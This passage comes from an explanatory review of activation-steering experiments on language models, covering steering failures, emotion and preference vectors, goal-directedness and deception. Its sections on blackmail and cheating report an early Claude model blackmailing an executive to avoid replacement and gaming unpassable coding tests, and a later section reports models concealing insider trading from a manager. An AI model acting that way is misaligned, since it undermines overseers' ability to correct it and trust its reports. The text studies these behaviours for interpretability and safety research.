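- **Responsiveness** is √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 50%, but only about 0.1 when P is 1% or 99%.
- **Alignment** is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a token's being associated with the concept and the change in its score.

With invented numbers, one weak factor is enough to make steering fail:

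| Situation | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three favourable | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +6 |
| Later layers barely react | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| P starts at 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| The edit favours other tokens | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −6 |

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

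All three factors depend on the text the model is processing. At any given point, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 of several thousand directions (the range of medians across four models). The best direction for promoting a concept in one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. As long as the output stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering on a prompt where the concept's words are very unlikely is therefore a poor test of whether the model represents the concept.

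They used these results to build "causal probes". For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, averaged over many texts, and trained a probe that could use only those. Compared with ordinary probes, the median steering score was 17% higher in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe picks up is therefore readable but has little effect on the output, and a probe can detect the concept almost as accurately without it.

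Causal probes steer better than ordinary probes, but that is not very impressive because ordinary probes steer so badly. Causal probes often did only about as well as a plain difference of averages. The method also selects directions for their effect on the output, so its success supports only the claim that those directions control the output. Because Shafran and Geva define a concept by its words, a high score may mean only that the model uses those words more often.

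### Vectors that work only some of the time

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

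Two properties of the contrast set predicted which steering vectors would work. The first was whether its pairs differed in a consistent direction. Suppose the activations in one pair differ by (3, 1) and those in another by (3, −1). The average, (3, 0), points in nearly the same direction as both. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which points in a very different direction from either. The second property was how cleanly the two groups of activations separated along the resulting vector.

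A longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), suggests that unreliable vectors are straight-line approximations to behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. If so, a vector's failure to steer is evidence that no single direction represents the behaviour, but the model may still represent it in another way. Both studies used one model and multiple-choice questions.

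A vector that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that vectors transferred less well between two settings when the unsteered model behaved differently in them. They call this a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. Low responsiveness may partly explain the poorer transfer.

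Results also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families. One of their methods was the function vector, which summarises a task from worked examples so that the model can do the task without seeing them. With the original settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached at least 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. After a search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads, 52% did, so many of the original failures were due to the settings. But in 24% of combinations, no setting they tried recovered even half of the accuracy.

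### Why failure doesn't prove absence

The researcher may have chosen the wrong direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about places that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, yet the model often made up an answer. Adding the difference between the average activations for the two groups made it refuse less often. But other directions also separated the names almost perfectly, and two of them were about 83 degrees apart. Rotating one of these by 15 degrees towards a direction that promotes refusal words raised refusals of harder questions, such as who signed an invented treaty, from 13% to 60%.

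A readable signal may also be an effect of the model's mistake rather than its cause. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a Llama model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common kind would have scored 66.7%. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none improved the answers. The probe read activations from the end of the finished response. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, accuracy was only 54%, where chance was 50%. Much of the signal therefore arises as the reasoning goes wrong, and changing it may not undo the mistake.

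However, erasing the signal reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas erasing random directions did no harm. Liu concludes that the signal overlaps with computation the model needs for the task. Steering may therefore affect the process that produces a fault without correcting the fault.

Steering can also fail because it comes too late. Liu cites work by Zur and colleagues in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though its activations still showed uncertainty. Steering can also fail at an early layer, where the information may be present in a form that later layers have yet to convert. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this by comparing how well linear and non-linear readers can extract the answer from a layer. If the non-linear reader does much better, adding a vector is unlikely to work.

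Finally, the model may undo the edit as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant topics. When asked about probability, the model began to discuss body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. It recovered like this in 3.8% of answers. Setting 26 autoencoder features to zero reduced this to 2.8%, so those features contribute to the recovery. The recovery is also partly a response to the off-topic text, because the unsteered model also corrected off-topic openings that the researchers had written for it. A test that scores only the finished answer would miss the edit's initial effect.

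### Holding the backup fixed

Philosophers have long discussed causes that have a backup. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have. Her throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that language models contain similar backups. Some attention heads, known as backup heads, start to contribute only when researchers disable the heads that normally perform the same function.

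A network of two units shows how this misleads. For an input x, which is 1 for a falsehood and 0 otherwise, the main unit is a = x. The backup is b = max(0, x − a), and the output is y = a + b:

| Input and edit | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, no edit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, subtract 1 from a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, subtract 1 from a and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
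| x = 0, add 1 to a | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting 1 from a doesn't change the output, although a produces the whole output when nobody edits the network. Woodward's definition of a direct cause handles this case because it holds the other variables fixed. Holding b at 0 reveals the effect of a, and 0 is a natural choice because b had that value on this input before the edit.

The choice is harder when both causes act at once. If a and b are both 1 and the output is the smaller of 1 and a + b, removing either unit alone doesn't change the output. To see a's effect, a researcher has to suspect that b matters and then change b's value. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of this in a large language model, where separate contributions usually add up. Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and activating it where it isn't. In the two-unit network, adding 1 to a on the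 input x = 0 shows that a affects the output, even if the researcher hasn't found the backup.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested both steering and removal on a direction that separates Chinese from English. Steering a small Qwen model towards English at layer 18 reduced the share of Chinese characters in its answers from 89% to 0.3%. Removing the direction in early or middle layers left the share close to 89%, while removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 18%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is one part of a broader representation of language. A backup representation of language would explain these results, but so would the size of the edit. Removal moves the activation only to the average of the two languages, whereas steering can push it well past that.

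### What successes and failures show together

Steering can also succeed where reading fails, so a failed reading doesn't show that steering won't work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that changed a model's behaviour even though the usual method of translating activations into words found nothing relevant. A more flexible probe found the missing information in five of ten such cases, and none of the methods found it in the other five. The information may have a form that these methods can't detect, or the edit may create a state that the unedited model doesn't have.

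When one edit works on some inputs and fails on others, the contrast can show that the model processes them differently. Galeone and colleagues added the same rotated vector for every question, and the model refused 60% of the harder questions about invented things but only 1.8% of those about real ones. Because the edit was identical, the difference must come from how the model processed the questions. Some information that separates the two groups therefore affects the output, even though the model often answers as if the invented things were real. The experiment doesn't show whether that information is knowledge or something more superficial, such as unfamiliar wording.

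When steering works on one task but fails on another, the failure can count against the mediation claim, but only if the edit changed the state it was supposed to change. Liu steered refusals successfully, which shows that the software worked but not that the medical vectors changed the intended state. Walsh and Barkett tried a more direct check by asking Gemma to label the same scenarios "realized" or "paper". Steering raised the share labelled "realized" from 14% to 20%, and reversing the vector lowered it to 12%. These shifts were small, the labels were barely better than chance, and some prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice.

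Suppose a cleaner experiment changed most of the labels but not the bets. The changed labels would show that the edit had altered information Gemma can use, which a null result alone can't show. Since the bets stayed the same, we would also know that the vector doesn't simply disrupt every answer. Together, these results would be good evidence that Gemma distinguishes paper losses from final ones but doesn't rely on that distinction at this layer when it bets.

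## What have steering experiments shown about values and goals?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions such as "blissful" and "desperate" changed the model's stated preferences among activities and how often it used blackmail in a test. The study offers better evidence than most for the mediation claim. It does not establish the attitude claim that the model wanted something, because a goal involves more than a change in one behaviour.

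### Building 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write stories in which a character experiences each emotion. Claude wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its own stories minus the average over all the emotions.

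Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from the vectors. Unlike balancing a contrast set, this doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted properties, but it removes only what varies in neutral text. If desperate characters usually face deadlines and neutral text rarely mentions deadlines, they will remain part of the "desperate" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues expect some confounds of this kind to remain, and report that their main findings also held without the removal step.

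The researchers then measured the vectors' activity without steering the model. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, with a different dose in each version of the message. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. Nothing else in the message changed, so the vectors carry information about how dangerous a situation is and don't just respond to emotional words.

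The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and don't persistently track the assistant's state. While Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the "afraid" vector follows the character. The researchers also wrote messages to which a good reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's. Readings at the end of the user's message had little relation to readings just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The reply's emotional content had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings just before it, and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. A high "desperate" reading therefore doesn't by itself show that the assistant is desperate, although the model may still keep track of the assistant's emotions by looking back at earlier activations.

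### Steering preferences between activities

To measure Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, using every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. From the answers they calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

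Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing it. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and activities with higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

For the steering test, the researchers split the activities in half. They added an emotion vector at the words describing an activity in one half, left the other half unsteered as a control, and repeated the questions. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and 15% of the time after a loss of 303. A bias towards answering "A" couldn't explain the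 result, because each activity appeared equally often in both positions.

### Why 35 vectors are better than one

If Sofroniew and colleagues had tested only "blissful", they would have established little beyond the control claim. At several layers, they added vectors half as long as a typical activation, so the edits could well have put the model in a divergent state and worked through a dormant pathway.

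The experiment tested 35 emotion vectors, and each vector's steering effect closely followed its correlation with the ratings in the unedited model (r = 0.85). Emotions that went with high ratings raised them when added, and those that went with low ratings lowered them. If steering had worked by accident, there would be little reason to expect this pattern. The result connects the effects of the edits to natural variation in the model's activations, so it is evidence for the mediation claim.

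It is weaker evidence than 35 independent successes would be, because the vectors have a lot in common. The main direction along which the emotion vectors differ closely matches people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). Pleasantness alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that each activity has a pleasantness p and an intensity q, which vary independently and by the same amount, and that its rating depends only on p, rising by 200 points per unit. An emotion vector of length one is (a, b), and its reading on an activity is ap + bq. The correlation between that reading and the rating is then exactly a, and adding the vector raises the rating by 200a:

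| Invented vector | (a, b) | Natural correlation with rating | Effect of steering on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful | (1, 0) | 1 | +200 |
| Excited | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +120 |
| Surprised | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | −160 |

The last two columns match perfectly, even though intensity has no effect and no emotion has an effect of its own. The real result therefore supports a causal role for something like pleasantness, but not separate causal roles for 35 emotions. Researchers could look for separate effects by comparing emotions that are equally unpleasant, such as some kinds of anger and fear.

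Work on reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards and penalties, also suggests that a broad variable of this kind exists. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained language models in a maze with no emotional content and built a vector from the runs that ended in punishment. The vector aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made models report negative states in unrelated tasks. The researchers interpret the vector as part of an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Such an estimate is not itself a goal, since we could know that a system is doing badly without knowing what it was trying to do.

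The preference test also doesn't show what the steering changed. Steering the words "format data into tables" toward "hostile" might make the model treat formatting as a hostile act, or it might change how much hostility counts against an activity. Either change would lower the rating. Claude also only said what it would prefer and never had to do any of the activities, so Sofroniew and colleagues call these self-reported preferences.

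### Blackmail and cheating

The study also tested the vectors on harmful behaviour. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases, though the released version rarely does so.

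Steering toward "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering toward "calm" made it less common. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail. Moderate steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with no secret to use for blackmail.

In a second experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. "Desperate" steering made the model cheat more often, and "calm" steering made it cheat less. Without steering, the model's "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. The blackmail transcripts showed a similar spike when the model noted that it had only seven minutes left. These readings fit the mediation claim, but they would look the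 same if the pressure of the situation separately caused both the high reading and the cheating. The steering results make it more plausible that the "desperate" representation plays a causal role, but they don't show how many of the original 22% of cases depended on it.

Steering away from "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Surprisingly, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, in some cases with no sign of emotion in the text. The "desperate" vector therefore doesn't work only by making the model write like a desperate person and then continue in character.

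*When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same finding to question the label. Desperate people tend to reason badly, but the model steered with "desperate" planned its blackmail efficiently. Its reasoning ran to 781 words, against 1,431 for the model steered away from "calm", and it finished a minute earlier. The post suggests that in these tests the vector represents the pursuit of a goal under tight constraints. Two transcripts can't establish this, but it is a serious alternative explanation, because most desperate characters in stories are also pursuing something under tight constraints. A contrast set could distinguish desperation from constrained goal pursuit by including desperate characters who have given up and composed characters working against a deadline.

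The control claim is well established for the version of Claude that Anthropic tested. The representation claim is reasonable if the concept represented is broadly that things are going badly, but less certain if it is desperation in particular. The attitude claim would require evidence that the model was trying to achieve something.

### How a goal differs from a habit

A goal produces different actions in different circumstances, towards the same end. A disposition, such as a habit or character trait, is a tendency to act in a certain way, whether or not the action serves any end. Someone who wants to catch a train may walk if they are early and run if they are late, while someone with a habit of running to the station runs every day, even when there are no trains. If an edit made both people run more, an observer who watched only the running could not tell which of them had the goal.

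The same is true of blackmail. Steering with "desperate" might strengthen a goal of avoiding replacement, or it might strengthen a disposition to do something drastic under pressure. The two explanations agree about the original test but disagree about others:

| Scenario | If steering strengthens the goal | If steering strengthens the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Only blackmail can prevent the replacement | More blackmail | More blackmail |
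| An honest appeal would work better | More appeals | More blackmail |
| The emails are just as tense, but the company has cancelled the replacement | No extra blackmail | More blackmail |

The results for "angry" weakly suggest that steering did not strengthen the goal of staying in service, because under strong steering the model revealed the secret its threat depended on. "Desperate" steering increased both blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, which serve different immediate ends but are both drastic responses to pressure. This fits a disposition, although a broader goal of not failing could also explain it.

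### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Researchers tried to edit a network's goals before steering language models became common. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a small network that takes a picture of a maze as input and outputs moves. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by rewarding it for reaching cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes divided, three measures of distance predicted which way it went 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

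Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids that roughly match the layout of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the activations were high where the cheese was. When Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value at another position, the network often went there instead.

This passes part of the test for a goal. The same kind of edit produced different moves in different mazes, depending on which moves led to the target, and a habit of turning right wouldn't do that. But places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

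Interchange interventions gave further evidence that the grids carry the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 grids with those from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the point where the routes divided. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. We shouldn't expect 100% in the first case, because a new cheese location can require the same turn and the network sometimes ignores cheese. The 11% shows that the grids carry something besides the cheese's location.

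These edits changed where the network went, but probably not its goal. Activity in the 11 grids indicates where the cheese is, so moving that activity is like giving the network false information about the maze.

Mini and colleagues also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often acted as if there were no cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. We might expect adding it to make the network seek cheese more if it strengthened a desire for cheese, but not if it signals that cheese is present, because the maze already contains cheese. By contrast, adding the vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away.

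### A language model that fetches useless keys

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a similar world, described in text, where it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid didn't significantly change its performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a fixed pattern of moves.

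In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. The model therefore seems to fetch keys when they serve its goal, but also to have a habit of going to them when they serve no purpose, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. The grids with doors could not have revealed this habit on their own, because the model always needed the key there.

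Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many errors therefore look like sensible moves based on a poor map rather than failures to pursue the goal.

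Editing was less successful. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations at every layer, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the move. Replacing the grid tokens' activations at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model represents its goal. Editing single layers at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the information they decoded with the probes causes the behaviour.

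### Preferences that depend on the character

Steering has had much larger effects on choices between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and let it complete whichever it chose. They used its choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each of several thousand tasks, then trained a probe to predict these estimates from the model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the estimates. They call the probe's direction the "preference vector".

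They then added the vector to the model's activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. Across the range of strengths they tested, the probability that Gemma chose a given task went from about 1% to about 99%, even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions had no effect. The largest edits were only 6% as long as a typical activation, so a divergent state is less of a concern than in the emotion study. However, the researchers chose this range after seeing the results, partly to keep the text coherent.

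The values the vector represented could change with the character the model was playing. Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma to play an evil character and measured how the probe rated harmful requests compared with harmless ones on the same topics. Normally it rated the harmful ones 4.5 points lower, but for the evil character it rated them 1.2 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text didn't reverse its rating, so the different words in the prompt probably don't fully explain the change. Steering with the vector controlled the choices of all six characters they tested. In open-ended conversation, it appeared to make the evil character more evil, but it had no measurable effect of that kind on the ordinary assistant.

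The vector therefore seems to represent something like "good from the current character's point of view". If so, the preferences belong to a character that a prompt can replace, and it would be misleading to say that the model values whatever the vector currently represents as good. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that all the characters shared and found no clear evidence of any. The vector also separated true statements from false ones by almost two standard deviations, so it might instead represent approval in general.

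The experiment provides little evidence about goals because it tested only single choices between two tasks. Someone with the goal of finishing a task would also look for another way when the obvious one was blocked, which the experiment did not test. The steering result may also not generalize, since the same method had no comparable effect on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. In that model, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also failed to predict the preferences of a sadistic character created by further training rather than by a prompt.

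Character traits are easier to establish than goals because a trait is, by definition, a tendency to behave in a certain way. Gilg and colleagues describe a related method by Chen and others, who built "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy and used them to predict and steer behaviour. To show that such a vector changes a trait, researchers need to find the expected change in many kinds of situation, but they don't need to show that the behaviour serves a goal.

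A value should also affect decisions in many situations. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a vector that contrasts deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, with consequentialism, which judges them by results. In a small Mistral model, steering with this vector shifted answers to moral dilemmas steadily in the expected direction but didn't affect either of two political tests. In a Gemma model, it didn't even affect answers to the dilemmas. The political result is weak evidence against calling the vector a moral value, since people who follow rules and people who weigh results can support the same party. A better test would use new decisions on which the two theories clearly disagree.

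### Acting on a state after the steering stops

In most of these experiments, steering was on while the model chose, so the vector may have pushed directly towards one answer. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this problem. They built a vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, and had models write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They steered each model only while it processed one of the zones, then turned steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

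Steering made the descriptions of a zone more cheerful or more gloomy, so the model could have chosen based on their wording. In a second version, the researchers therefore used descriptions written without steering. They applied the vector only while the model read about one zone and stored its intermediate results, which language models keep to avoid reprocessing earlier text. The words were the same in every condition, and only these stored results differed. Positive steering still made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering less likely. The effect was clear in five of seven models.

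Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed in all the models that had shown it. If steering had only made a zone's name more likely to come up, these models would have given the same name again. This is a small version of the test for a goal, because the same hidden difference led to opposite answers that both fitted the aim of ending up in the better zone.

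However, the model didn't seem to be acting on its own experience. Steering affected its choice about as much when the text described visits by Maya as when it described the model's own visits. Steering also changed the model's prediction of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the place. In terms of the thermostat, steering seems to have changed the model's information about a zone, while a preference for good places was already there.

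They also found that OLMo-2-32B already had almost the same direction for pleasantness after only its initial training, but steering along it at that point had little effect on the choice of zone. Most of the effect appeared during a later stage, in which developers train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A model can therefore represent a state as good or bad before that representation affects its choices.

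Finally, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo tools to control its own steering. One tool applied an unexplained "adjustment" and the other cleared it. The model cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns and weaker negative steering on about 21%, compared with 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. It rarely sought positive steering, trying the first tool in 13.5% of conversations after strong positive steering and in 10% after no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So if the model has a goal here, it is closer to escaping bad states than to seeking good ones.

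But in this experiment steering was on while the model decided whether to clear it. Negative steering may make the model write as if something has gone wrong, and resetting is a common response to a fault. A habit of resetting would then produce the same figures. Berg and Kaiser describe a stricter test from *The Pain Axis* (2026), in which a steered model could press a button to remove a pain-related vector, but only by doing worse at its task. Pressing the button would be better evidence of a goal, provided that the model pressed it less often as the loss in task performance grew and stopped when the button no longer removed the vector.

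## What have steering experiments shown about deception and honest self-report?

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as an output that misrepresents information the system has, with the intent to mislead the recipient and achieve an objective. A false statement alone does not meet this definition. Someone who repeats a myth they believe is not misrepresenting the information they have, and an actor playing a liar does not intend to mislead the audience.

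Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it trades and then denies having done so. The denial comes from a coin toss rather than an aim to mislead, though a transcript of such a run looks deceptive.

A model can also lack the belief that a lie would contradict. Shkolnikov told two open models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt named a secret choice, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. A model that was only told to choose isn't lying if its answer later changes, because it hadn't made a choice to misreport.

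### What a deception vector varies

Contrast sets for deception seldom vary all three ingredients and seldom isolate one:

| Contrast | False or misleading message | Contrary information | Aim to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | Varies | Not controlled | Absent from both |
| Instructions to be honest or to lie | Varies | Same in both, if the model knows the answer | Supplied by the instruction |
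| Revealing or withholding a secret | Withholding needn't involve one | Same in both | Not established |
| Honest and self-serving advice | Varies | Same in both | May vary, along with the advice |

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) classed a response as non-deceptive if the model revealed a secret key and as deceptive otherwise. It counted a feature as a "deception feature" if steering with it reversed the outcome, and found 112. But a model can openly refuse to reveal a key without deceiving anyone, so some of these features may concern refusal or confidentiality.

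*The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a scenario closer to deception, in which an investment adviser earns more commission from one of the options. The researchers built vectors from the sentences in which the model's reasoning settled on honest or deceptive advice. The honest and deceptive sentences may differ in their aim, but they also differ in which option they favour and how they justify it.

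Shkolnikov tried to isolate the aim of deceiving by varying what the recipient knew. In a simulated trading firm, a model had traded on a tip and had to tell its manager whether it had received inside information. If the manager already knew about the tip, a denial couldn't mislead her. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't know. These differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. They were 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

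This is evidence that the chance of misleading someone affected the models' preferences, but not that the models had their own goal of doing so. Telling a model to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains. Under positive framing, the instruction increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. If the model had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have reduced concealment when it forfeited the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.

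Steering can at least test whether a vector built from instructed lying affects lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares vectors from both kinds of deception on prompts where the model deceives without an instruction. Another model scored how much the answers fabricated:

| Source of the vector | No steering | Strength −0.5 | Strength −1 | Strength −1.5 |
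|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, end of prompt | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Instructed deception, response | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous deception, end of prompt | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous deception, response | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions | – | 4.5 to 7.0 | 4.1 to 10.5 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

At the weakest setting, all four vectors reduced fabrication more than any random direction did. The vectors derived from instructed deception also worked on spontaneous deception, so they contain more than obedience to an instruction to lie. But subtracting more of a "deception" vector did not make the model steadily more honest. At a setting of −1, one of the vectors more than tripled the fabrication score while the text stayed almost fully coherent. A researcher who tried only that setting might have concluded that the vector represented honesty.

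### Suppressing "deception" and claims of consciousness

The best-known steering result about deception and self-report comes from Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They began with a prompt that didn't mention consciousness but told a model to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked seven commercial models what the direct subjective experience was, if any, and the models described one in 66% to 100% of trials. Six of the seven almost never did so after writing about Roman history, after generating ideas about consciousness, or with no preparation. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial with no preparation.

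The steering experiment used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and autoencoder features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". Berg and colleagues gave Llama the same self-referential prompt and then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", with a request for an honest answer. They first varied six features separately, and suppressing each one increased the claims of consciousness. Then, in each trial, they chose two to four features at random from their set and suppressed or amplified them together:

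| Preparation | Claims with features suppressed | Claims with features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Writing Roman history | 0% | 0% |
| Generating ideas about consciousness | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The self-referential figures come from 50 trials per condition and the others from 20. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the control claim is secure for this prompt and model. The direction of the difference is surprising, because if claims of consciousness were lies or role-play, we might expect amplifying these features to produce more such claims.

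Berg and colleagues suggest that the features affect honesty in general. They tested this on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, where the model scored 44% with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. The model scored higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They write that the results, taken at face value, imply that models may be role-playing when they deny experience. They don't claim that the models are conscious, and an honest report of experience can still be mistaken.

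The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. The grading model had to label each answer either "truthful" or "deceptive", with no separate category for honest mistakes. Comparing suppression with amplification also doesn't show which of them changed the score. Amplification may simply have made the answers worse.

Berg and colleagues don't report steering unrelated features equally strongly for comparison, so we don't know how many other features would have changed the claims as much. The feature set also mixes deception with role-play, as the invented variable D = F + R did earlier, and we can't tell from the combined result which of the two matters.

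### What would tell the explanations apart?

Several explanations fit the main result, but they make different predictions about experiments that Berg and colleagues didn't run:

| What suppression might do | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Make the model report what it represents as true | It should increase denials when the model represents "no" as the truth, as well as increasing true claims |
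| Stop the model playing the part of an unfeeling machine | If a prompt assigns the part of a conscious being instead, suppression should reduce claims of consciousness |
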